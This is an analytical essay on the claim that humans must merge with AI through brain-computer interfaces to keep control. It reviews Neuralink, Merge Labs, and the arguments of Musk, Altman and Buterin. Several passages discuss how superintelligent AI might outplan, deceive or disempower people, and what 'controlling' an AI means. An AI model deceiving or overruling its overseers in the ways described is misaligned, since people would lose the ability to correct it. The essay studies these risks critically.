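# The argument that humans must merge with AI to stay in control

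## What does "merging with AI" mean, and where did the idea come from?

Some technologists argue that people can keep control of the future only by joining their minds closely to artificial intelligence, usually through a device in or near the brain. The best known are Elon Musk, founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink; Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain; and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. In this argument, a merger is a lasting link between a person and an AI, close enough that the two act as one agent. People have control to the extent that their goals affect what happens. Control can belong to one person or to humanity as a whole, and a device that gives its owner a great deal of power might leave everyone else with less.

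The argument for merging stems from a fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at all such tasks could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He thought this would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." People who argue for merging tend to doubt that anyone can count on that condition being met.

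### What a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Neuralink's implant reads signals. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's magazine story about the company's first patient, describes how a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Neurons produce small electrical pulses when they fire, and each electrode picks up the pulses of the neurons beside it. When the patient tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it, software trained to match patterns of firing to movements moves a cursor on a screen.

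A device writes to the brain by stimulating neurons with current, light or sound to change their activity. Doctors have done a crude version of this for decades, using deep-brain stimulators to calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but nobody knows how to write a thought.

Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that implanted electrodes work best when they touch the neurons, but pushing them deeper risks damage, and the scar tissue that forms around them weakens the signal over time. An implant also usually covers one small area, so a patient who wants to move a cursor needs it in the motor cortex, and a patient who wants to speak needs it in a speech area. A non-invasive BCI avoids surgery. The most familiar kind, EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp to record from most of the brain at once, but the signals are badly blurred.

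Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. It attributes the blur of EEG to the way electric fields spread through the head, so adding more sensors would not fix it. Aleph sells a rival method, which gives it an incentive to criticize both. Its method sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Other companies are also trying ultrasound, including Bridge Neurotech, which raised $13.5 million to read the brain this way without surgery, as Constantin reported in *The pieces are finally in place* (2026).

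In November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of living cells, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where the cells would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals to them. A patent is a long way from a device in a patient, but this one covers both reading and writing, which any real merger would need.

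### Four things people call merging

The word "merging" covers at least four different things, and writers on the subject slide between them.

The loosest form of merging is the constant use of phones and chatbots. A person who does this may rely on a machine for memory, directions and much of their judgment, but everything still passes through the eyes, ears and fingers. A high-bandwidth brain-computer interface (BCI) would add a direct channel between brain and machine that carries far more information per second than typing or speech. The brain would stay intact, with the AI outside it. Replacing parts of the brain with artificial components goes further, perhaps continuing piece by piece until little of the original remains. Uploading means copying the whole organisation of a brain into a computer and running it there, with no need for the body.

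The argument about control mostly concerns the high-bandwidth BCI, because that is what the companies are trying to build and because it leaves a recognisable human being at one end of the link, whose goals might or might not prevail. Replacement and uploading are beyond anyone's present ability, and they raise the prior question of whether the same person would survive the process. Neuralink's grafted neurons sound like replacement but belong with the BCIs, since they are meant to carry signals to and from the patient's existing brain.

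Evidence for one of the four is often weak evidence for another, so it helps to keep them separate. The fact that billions of people carry phones shows that people will accept a useful device in a pocket, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the device were wired to the cortex and more intelligent than its owner.

### From partnership to defence

The idea of tightly coupling brains and computers is almost as old as the computer industry, and it did not start out as a plan for keeping humans in control. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (March 1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought." His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, two very different organisms that cannot live without each other.

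Part of Licklider's evidence came from a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think, by hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. Once he had a graph in front of him, he could find the answer in seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but he drew the reasonable lesson that machines should take over the clerical work and leave people the questions and the judgments. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices," which is close to a complaint that Musk would make more than half a century later. Licklider wanted screens that a person and a computer could both draw on, machines that recognised about 2,000 spoken words, and computers that split their time among many users, but his proposals did not involve surgery.

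Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years." He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and presented the partnership as the stage before that. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. So one of the first people to argue for close coupling expected it to be intellectually thrilling but temporary, and did not expect it to keep humans dominant.

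The word "cyborg" dates from September of the same year and has even less to do with AI. *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, proposed adapting the astronaut's body to space instead of carrying an earthly environment in a capsule. Their cyborg was a body with added devices that regulate it automatically, below the level of consciousness. One such device already worked, a small osmotic pump that sits under the skin and releases a drug at a steady rate, and the paper included a photograph of a rat with one implanted. Clynes and Kline suggested that the pump, if connected to a sensor, could hold an astronaut's blood pressure at whatever level space required. They wanted people free to explore and think, and an astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine." By their definition, someone wearing a modern insulin pump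 that measures blood sugar and sets its own dose is closer to being a cyborg than someone using a chatbot.

Vinge combined the ideas of human-computer coupling and machine superintelligence in a 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He named several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. One was AI as most people imagine it. Others involved people, through computer networks that "wake up" together with their users or interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. He called this human route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier, because building on a mind that already works should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one from scratch. Many of his proposals were modest, such as teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better decision-support software, and network access away from the desk.

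He was more cautious about wiring the brain directly. He wrote that a link of only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. Tapping into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He thought that adding a fast new channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be vastly harder. He suspected that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

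Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but after looking over his own proposals he could not say that it was. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite." Vinge also worried that, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, an amplified person might be less kind than a creature that engineers built from scratch. His doubts are awkward for later advocates because he shared their starting point. He believed that no law could stop superhuman intelligence, since a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first, and that no confinement would hold it. Even so, he claimed only that amplification might give people more options.

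Stephen Hawking was less hesitant when the German magazine *Focus* asked him in 2001 whether robots or genetically engineered humans were more likely to succeed mankind. His answer reached English readers through a German translation, and the press presented it mainly as a call to redesign human DNA. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, for instance, led with genetic engineering and gave connecting computers to brains as the alternative. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, then obtained the original English from Hawking, and its emphasis was nearly the reverse. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be slow because one must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He said people therefore urgently needed direct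 connections between brains and computers, "so that computers can add to human intelligence rather than be in opposition," in the wording that Highfield (2001) printed in the *Daily Telegraph* that October.

Hawking was making the basic merger argument, which is that machines are gaining on us and may take over, so we should connect them to our brains. He gave a reason to hurry, but he did not explain why a computer connected to someone's brain would act in that person's interest. The connection also would not make the brain itself improve any faster, and slowness was his complaint about genetic engineering.

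Kurzweil replied within days in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He judged Hawking's sense of how fast machines were advancing "essentially on target", but dismissed engineering the next generation's genes as absurdly slow. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave the idea of merging with AI its fullest popular treatment. He expected microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to link neurons to computers, and he predicted a transformation in 2045 in which the nonbiological part of human intelligence would come to dwarf the biological part. He saw this less as a rescue plan than as the next stage of evolution, which he considered inevitable. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up developing a BCI that uses nanoparticles the user snorts instead of surgery, as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

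From 2016 on, Musk argued publicly that people would need a much faster link to computers to keep up with AI, and that year he founded Neuralink to build one. People in Silicon Valley came to call the hoped-for merger of humans and AI "the Merge." Altman used the phrase as the title of a 2017 blog post, and Neuralink's best-funded new rival is named after it.

### Who is building towards it in 2026

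Neuralink makes a coin-sized implant that sits in the skull and lets paralysed people operate computers by intending to move. More than 30 people have taken part in its work. In late November 2026, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device.

Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026. It had raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell and others, an unusually large first round of funding. Three of its six co-founders are BCI researchers: Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. The others are the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Altman "in a personal capacity," according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). The *Financial Times* had reported the previous August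 that Altman would help found the company but not invest in it himself, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

Its stated mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience." It plans to do this without putting electrodes in brain tissue. Electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and record only nearby neurons. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres, and Norman told Core Memory that it resolves detail down to a hundred microns. That is still several times the width of a typical neuron's cell body, so the researchers want to add proteins to the neurons that make their activity show up more clearly in the ultrasound. They have not disclosed how they would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough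 through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might rest on the membrane around the brain, which would still require opening the skull. Blania expects the work to take many years.

Blania also gave a reason for doing it that differs from Hawking's. He told Core Memory that very capable AI is coming, and that a device that lets people use it to imagine and understand more is as important as the AI itself, because the device makes the technology meaningful to them. Neither Blania in that interview nor OpenAI in its announcement presented the device as a defence against machines taking over, though Altman has made that case elsewhere.

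No implant in use today gives anyone superhuman thought. Today's implants restore to patients some of what other people do with their hands or voices. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a diving accident at a lake, received the first Neuralink device in January 2024. Before that, he moved a cursor with a stick in his mouth. Now he can browse, send messages and play video games by thinking about where the cursor should go. Vance's description of AI "fused right into his brain" is a stretch. The threads in Arbaugh's cortex pick up the movements he intends, and software running outside his neurons interprets them, but neither helps him choose a move when he plays chess.

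Norman argues that restoring lost functions and creating new ones lie on a continuum, so current medical devices will develop into enhancements. That may happen, but every step so far has been toward restoring lost functions. Neuralink's new LINK trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. As Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant does not cure the disease or bring back movement, sensation or natural speech. It is still investigational, and even a successful trial would not by itself allow the company to sell it. Neuralink's announcement did not include the number of patients it will enrol or a date for the results.

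## What are the premises of the argument?

No clinical trial at Neuralink or Merge Labs will settle whether people have to merge with AI to stay in control. That claim depends on a chain of reasoning, and its advocates seldom write out the whole chain. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, reviewed the case for using BCIs to make AI safe and concluded that nobody had explained the path from one to the other in enough detail. Pieced together from its main versions, the argument runs as follows:

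1. Inevitability: someone will build AI far more capable than unaided people, whatever any one actor does.
2. Obsolescence: once such AI exists, unaugmented people (those who have not raised their abilities by technical means) lose their influence over outcomes.
3. Sharing: people closely linked to an AI can use its abilities as their own.
4. Bandwidth: the main limit on that link is how slowly information moves between brain and machine.
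5. Steering: in the linked pair, the human's goals go on setting the direction.
6. Access: enough people will have such a link that control rests with humanity and not with a few.
7. No-alternative: no other measure would keep people in control as well as merging would.

Conclusion: people must merge with AI to stay in control.

### Would help, best option, must

Not every advocate needs all seven premises. Someone who claims only that merging would help needs Sharing and Steering, because a link adds to people's power only if it gives them the AI's abilities and the AI doesn't set the goals. They also need Bandwidth if merging means a faster interface, which would be little use unless slowness was the main obstacle. They need Access if they claim that merging would help humanity and not merely the owner of the device. They don't need Inevitability or Obsolescence, because a chemist who could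 think with an AI's help would benefit even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

An advocate who calls merging our best option also needs No-alternative, the premise that compares merging with everything else people might do. They might make AI reliably obedient, cap its abilities, spread many rival AIs among many owners, or agree not to build superintelligence at all. That last option is compatible with Inevitability, which is limited by the words "whatever any one actor does." Even if no single company or country can prevent superintelligence by holding back, all of them together might be able to.

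"We must merge" is an even stronger claim, and it does require Inevitability and Obsolescence, since together they imply that people who stay as they are will lose control. But these premises don't establish that we must merge, even combined with No-alternative. Under No-alternative, every other measure works less well than merging, but one of them may still work well enough. The advocate has to show that none does. Suppose an international agreement would preserve nearly all of humanity's say over its future, and merging would preserve slightly more but require brain surgery for billions of people. Merging would be the best way to keep control, but it would still be reasonable to refuse.

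The advocate also has to assume that staying in control is worth merging with AI. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, questioned this in a 2024 interview with Buterin. Wiblin said he had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he did not understand ran the world and kept him safe, and he did not find the idea of returning to that so horrible. Buterin replied that many people who are rich enough to retire in comfort keep working because they want to do bigger things, though he conceded that people differ on this. Someone who agrees with Wiblin could accept all seven premises and still decline the implant.

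### Musk: a faster link

Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, interviewed Musk about six months after they had helped create OpenAI. Musk was then less worried about an AI developing a will of its own than about someone misusing or stealing a powerful one. He wanted AI to be widely available, so that no small group controlled it, and he wanted people to have a high-bandwidth interface to the cortex. If anyone who wanted to could become an "AI human symbiote," he said, that would also solve the control problem, "because we are the AI, collectively." He stressed that he was making a prediction, and that this was the best of the alternatives he could think of.

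In Dubai the following February, he said that such an interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem," as Fortune reported. The usefulness problem is that people may have nothing left to contribute once machines outpace them. One device might not solve both problems, because an interface could keep someone employable without giving them any power over a superintelligence. Someone could also hold a veto over an AI and still have no useful work to do.

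The fullest early statement of Musk's case is Tim Urban's Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), for which Urban interviewed him. In 2015, Musk had told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI. Two years later, he said his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way. This is roughly how he came to accept the Inevitability premise.

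Musk's next premise is that people send information to computers very slowly, often with two thumbs on a phone. If the connection stays that slow, he argued, people will be only weakly integrated with AI, and the AI will "go by itself." The more separate it is, in his view, the more likely it is to turn against them. With a fast enough connection, AI would instead become a third layer of the person's own mind, above the limbic system and the cortex. Shen (2017), in *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He’s Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*, quoted a tweet in which Musk summarized this argument, saying he hoped Neuralink would "avoid AI becoming other."

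So Musk tries to derive Steering from Bandwidth. He treats the speed of the connection as what makes the AI's goals the person's goals. But Bandwidth is about how fast information moves, while Steering is about which end of the link the goals come from, so a reader could accept Bandwidth and still want an argument for Steering.

Wide access to the technology is very important in Musk's version of the argument. He told Urban that there could be "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" making decisions together, and that one Superman is dangerous in a way that a planet of them is not. In 2018 he told Axios, in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it.

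He also relied on an assumption about timing that is missing from the list of seven. He told Urban that people should not develop superintelligence too far before a merged interface existed, and he guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use one in 8 to 10 years, between 2025 and 2027. If the interface comes too late, the other premises could all eventually be true without helping anyone keep control.

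Urban pointed out that even a linked brain would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk granted that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. He was defending the claim that merging would help, whereas Urban had questioned whether it would help enough.

### Altman: two species, one team

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot," so his argument hardly depends on bandwidth. He thought the merge had already started, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He also thought it probably could not be stopped, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow.

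His main argument is that two species will fight if they want the same thing and only one can have it. Humans and superhuman AI would both want to be the dominant species. It would therefore be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else," which makes a merge "probably our best-case scenario." He guessed that if people do not work out how to merge successfully, they will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then stops running.

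The argument assumes that an AI would want to dominate. It also assumes that joining two parties ends the conflict between them, yet humans are already one species and have fought each other for dominance throughout recorded history. Altman's team would stay at peace because its members care about one another. A machine that cared about people would not have to be wired into them, and Altman does not explain in his post why wiring an indifferent machine into someone's brain would make it care. He needs a further premise, perhaps Musk's claim that closeness produces common goals.

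Altman did not claim that the human would be in charge, either. His examples of the merge in progress are cases where algorithms steer people, and he admitted that he found them very hard to resist. His tone has since changed. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes a May 2026 post in which he says OpenAI wants tools that "augment and elevate people."

### Buterin: the alternatives look worse

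Buterin devotes most of his version of the argument, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), to defending No-alternative. He considers two other ways of living with superintelligence and rejects both before he turns to merging.

One alternative to merging is to let a single global body build superintelligence and govern it well. Buterin objects that people do not trust anyone with that much power. He ran nine small Twitter polls asking people to choose between delaying advanced AI by a decade and letting one group monopolise it, naming a different group each time. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls are decent evidence that Buterin's followers oppose a monopoly, but he did not ask about merging, and delay is itself an alternative to merging. Buterin also wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing schemes.

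The other is to have many AIs of similar strength, so that none can dominate. He drew on his experience with Ethereum, whose developers try to stop any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He doubted that such a balance would last among AIs that could improve themselves, since the strongest might pull ahead very quickly. Even if it lasted, he thought humans would end up as pets.

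The remaining alternative is to stop superintelligence altogether, which Buterin thought would take a world government able to catch every small group working on its own computers. Otherwise, he argued, someone will eventually build a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and people using tools with their hands will not be able to compete with it. A BCI would shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Buterin's point about delay differs slightly from Musk's, which is about how much information is exchanged. Buterin added that human feedback at every step would make the AI less likely to do something terrible on its own.

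He worried that the technology might widen the advantages of people who are already powerful, so he wanted a security-minded open-source movement to take a leading role in developing it. Beyond BCIs, he foresaw biological improvements to the brain and eventually uploading. He told Wiblin that he could be "totally wrong" about the route and that people should probably explore ten routes at once.

| Premise | Musk, 2016–2018 | Altman, 2017 | Buterin, 2023 |
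|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Yes | Yes, "probably" | Yes, unless a world government can police everyone |
| Obsolescence | Yes | Yes, through conflict between species | Yes, because AI thinks so much faster |
| Sharing | Yes | Left vague | Yes |
| Bandwidth | Central | Not needed | Partly; he stresses delay and mental effort |
| Steering | Yes, because the AI becomes part of the person | No; mutual care takes its place | Yes, through constant human feedback |
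| Access | Yes, for anyone who wants it | Implied by "one team" | A worry, which open source might ease |
| No-alternative | Asserted | Asserted | Argued at length |

Musk called merging the best available alternative, Altman said it was probably the best case, and Buterin called it the "most natural option." Axios used the word "must" in its headline, but Musk didn't use it in the remarks Axios quoted. Urban came closer to saying "must" when he wrote that Musk saw only one good option, "to be AI."

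Most of the less famous versions, like Buterin's, work by elimination. In episode 222 of The Jim Rutt Show, Trent McConaghy discussed the problems with slowing AI down, balancing AIs against each other and pulling the plug, and argued for competing with superintelligence through very high-bandwidth BCIs. The newsletter Hyperdimensional warns that limiting AI enough to avoid the gamble would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and hopes for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" instead. The academic paper *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) relies more on Sharing. It favours adding new components to the brain over replacing parts of it, because the brain's own limits would constrain additions less than replacements.

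### What "control" might mean

Musk said that merging would solve the control problem, a term he borrowed from AI researchers, who use it more narrowly. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes it as a problem between an employer and an agent, in which humans want to be sure that the superintelligence they create will act in their interests. The paper summarises a list of solutions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, some of which limit what the AI can do, while others try to give it acceptable motives. The list includes merging, which it calls augmentation and which means adding AI to a "benign" system such as a human brain. This is supposed to work because the brain's motives are already good, so the speed of the connection doesn't matter. Vinge's fear that an amplified human might be less kind than a purpose-built machine is an objection to the assumption that the brain's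 motives are good.

Control in that sense is the ability to stop or correct an AI. Advocates of merging often mean something else, which may be either one person's agency or humanity's say over its own future. Buterin conflated these two in an answer to Wiblin, saying that individual humans would have basically no agency and then that "we" would have nothing to say about the path of the universe.

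Later in the same interview, Buterin described a future that shows how far apart they are. It comes from *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded human minds. Minds that run on computers can reproduce quickly. Even if nearly all of them choose not to, the few who do will soon make up most of the population, and reproduction will continue until nobody has any resources to spare. Buterin compared the result to the lives of early 19th-century factory workers. He feared that only less and less conscious minds would be able to pay for their own computing. He said his instinct in such a world might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light.

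Uploading is the most complete form of merger, and in this story it works. Each upload is still a human mind with its own goals, and it can decide whether to reproduce, what to work on, or whether to board the spacecraft. But nobody can change where the society is heading, because anyone who holds back makes room for someone who doesn't. Individuals would have kept their agency, at least for a while, but humanity would have lost its say over its future.

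The same split could happen much sooner and with less exotic technology. If ten thousand people had excellent links to superintelligent AI and eight billion had none, those ten thousand might have more agency than anyone in history, but humanity as a whole would have less say than it has now.

The ability to correct an AI is distinct from both. An operator can shut down a misbehaving system in a data centre, but if the system is part of how a billion people think, shutting it down would disable those people, and they might oppose it. A world body with the power to switch off any AI would preserve the ability to correct it without giving ordinary people more agency than they have today.

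Having control is also different from appearing to have it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for AI systems that are loyal, open about what they do, and required to get informed consent for important decisions, so that people have "real authority" and more than nominal control. By that standard, a merged person who approves every suggestion from the implant without understanding any of them has control in name only. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) counts the human-AI hybrid as a fifth type of control. Another type is a friendly superintelligence that decides for itself what would make people happy and safe. Yampolskiy notes that the AI is in control in that case, however well the people are doing.

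### Why the weakest premise matters most

The argument needs all of its premises to be true, so it cannot make the conclusion more probable than the least probable premise. If someone is 95% sure of six premises and 20% sure of Steering, the argument can justify at most 20% confidence in the conclusion, however strong the evidence about bandwidth is.

The argument as a whole usually deserves less confidence than its individual premises, because doubts add up. Suppose each of the seven premises has a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. For the three premises behind "a faster link would help its owner," the figure is 73%. The premises are probably not independent, since Steering is easier to imagine if Sharing is true. Dependence could raise the 48% to as much as 90%, if the premises are all true or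 all false together, or lower it to as little as 30%, if no two can be false together. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how an argument can sound convincing at every step and still have only about an even chance that all its premises are true. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but it would need a different argument to support it.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Bandwidth is the most clearly empirical, because researchers can measure how many bits per second pass through an interface and observe what people can do as that rate rises. Obsolescence is also largely empirical, though it is a forecast. The part of Sharing about what a linked person could accomplish is largely empirical too.

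The rest of Sharing is conceptual, because it depends on what it means to use an ability "as one's own." Urban found this hard to grasp even with Musk's help. One night he understood how an AI could be *him* rather than a voice in his head, but he lost that understanding the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend. Steering is similarly difficult because if an AI has helped to shape what someone wants, it is unclear which of that person's goals count as the human's, and a brain recording alone would not settle the question. Whether a person would survive the more extreme forms of merging is also a conceptual question. An essay in Nautilus warns that people who enhance themselves may each, "unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process." If that is right, the person who ends up in control will not be the one who chose to merge.

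Access, No-alternative and Inevitability are mostly political, because their truth depends on what governments, companies and voters decide to do. A public programme that offered everyone an implant would support Access. A company that is convinced nobody can stop the race to superintelligence has a reason to join it, and joining makes Inevitability a little more likely to be true. Obsolescence is partly political too. Votes and property rights give people influence today whether or not they are clever, and how long that influence would last alongside far more capable machines depends partly on the laws people make before such machines arrive.

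## Would people without augmentation become like pets to a superintelligent AI?

Advocates of merging usually defend the Obsolescence premise, the claim that unaugmented people will lose their influence once superintelligence exists, by comparing people to animals. At the Code Conference in June 2016, Musk said that even in the "benign scenario," people would be so far below AI in intelligence that they would be pets, "like a house cat," according to The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us*. ScienceAlert quoted him as adding that he didn't love the idea, and that the best solution he could see was to give the brain an AI layer.

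### Pets and apes

The English writer Samuel Butler made this comparison long before Musk, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man," and that they would probably be better off than in their "present wild state." The letter is partly satire and ends with a call to destroy every machine.

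The best-known comparison of people to an AI's pets is a quotation that may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Muehlhauser (2016) checked the sources of many old AI forecasts and found good reasons to distrust the article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach had attributed to him, and he later called one of them, a forecast of human-level AI within eight years, "made up." Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. It is unclear whether Minsky's denial covered the line about pets.

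Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, kept changing his mind about whether to worry about AI. At a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast, he said that people would become "the dogs of the house" because every new technology does work that people used to do (9to5Mac). Kline's *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know* quotes him wondering in 2015 whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on." By that June he was more optimistic. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reported his view that robots would look after people because people were the "gods originally," and that none of this would happen for hundreds of years.

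Altman and Musk have also compared people to wild apes. In his 2017 post, Altman suggested that an AI might find the differences between people and bonobos "barely worth discussing." Musk told Axios the following year that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into very small habitats. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, available as the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten, and said his philosophy was now to "enjoy the ride." He said the gap between AI and people would be far wider than the one between people and chimpanzees, and that nobody can imagine chimpanzees being in charge.

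A house cat is warm and well fed but decides almost nothing. A wild chimpanzee decides how to spend its day but has no say over whether people cut down its forest. Wozniak's cheerful version therefore doesn't count against the Obsolescence premise, which is about influence, not comfort.

### Two ways to lose influence

An animal can lose out to people in two ways, which the comparisons tend to confuse. In the first, the stronger party overrules the weaker one, as when an owner takes a cat off the table even though it wants to stay there. An AI could do the same to people by outplanning, deceiving or outbidding them, but only if it wanted something that they didn't and was free to pursue it. Altman's story of two species that both want to be dominant and Musk's remark about chimpanzees are both examples of this kind.

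In the second case, people stop being needed, as horses did when their owners bought tractors, and nobody has to overrule anyone. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines depended on people to build, fuel and repair them, but he noticed that this reason would disappear if machines learned to reproduce. Darrach's article, though unreliable about robots, described the same process from the human side. Officials and businesses would hand more and more of the economy to computers because the computers did the job better, until switching them off would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

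*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this second route. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, both because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought to run. A state that needs healthy soldiers and literate clerks has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools even if nobody demands them. People overlook this second reason because no large society has ever run without human work and thought.

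AI could weaken both supports by taking over the work. In the economy, most people get their spending power from wages, and companies decide what to make based on what people buy. As wages shrink relative to everything else, companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to serve whoever has the money, which could include other companies run by AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people get richer but control a shrinking fraction of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which they can no longer afford what they need.

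Culture could go the same way. Until recently, people had to invent and pass on every song, rumour and ideology, which put some limit on how much these could harm the people who spread them. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas too, and the ideas that spread best may be those that exploit human weaknesses.

Governments matter most, because people might use them to repair the damage elsewhere. Today a government relies on its citizens to pay taxes and to work as soldiers, police and officials. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines could withstand a general strike, and it would not need troops who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes and are often less responsive to their people. Elections might continue, but politicians would risk less by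 ignoring voters.

Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that have grown rich on AI can lobby for laws that speed up automation, and a culture full of machine-made content can make the change seem normal. Eventually, people don't have enough resources to influence what happens, and perhaps not enough to survive. This can happen without any AI rebelling or even wanting power, if managers and ministers keep choosing the cheaper and better option.

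This route is a problem for the case for merging, because people lose influence when their work is no longer needed. An implant would help only as long as a person with an AI did that work better than the AI alone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, and they quarrel, organise and push back. He faults Kulveit and colleagues for describing a slide into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition," and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also thinks the upheaval may come early, because the mere expectation of superintelligence could set off large political conflicts before anyone builds it, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail when customers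 rush to withdraw their money.

Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, so an unopposed decline is hard to believe. But strikes work because employers need workers, and tax revolts work because states need money. As automation advances, people have less to withhold. His objection is therefore much stronger for the early stages than for the late ones, and people who dislike the prospect have good reason to resist early.

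### Cats did not build their owners

The animal comparison leaves out some large differences between people and cats. People build AI systems, train them towards goals that people select, and own the computers they run on. Cats have none of these advantages over their owners, and chimpanzees had none when the human line surpassed them.

Each advantage is weaker than it sounds. Engineers can aim to give a system one goal and end up giving it another, and they may find it hard to check its goals if they can't follow its reasoning. Altman wrote in his 2017 post that no single person still understood the algorithms behind social media feeds and search engines, which were simple by today's standards. Legal title protects owners only to the extent that courts and police enforce it. A child who inherits a company may own every share, but the adults who manage it for the child can rob the child unless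 a judge stops them.

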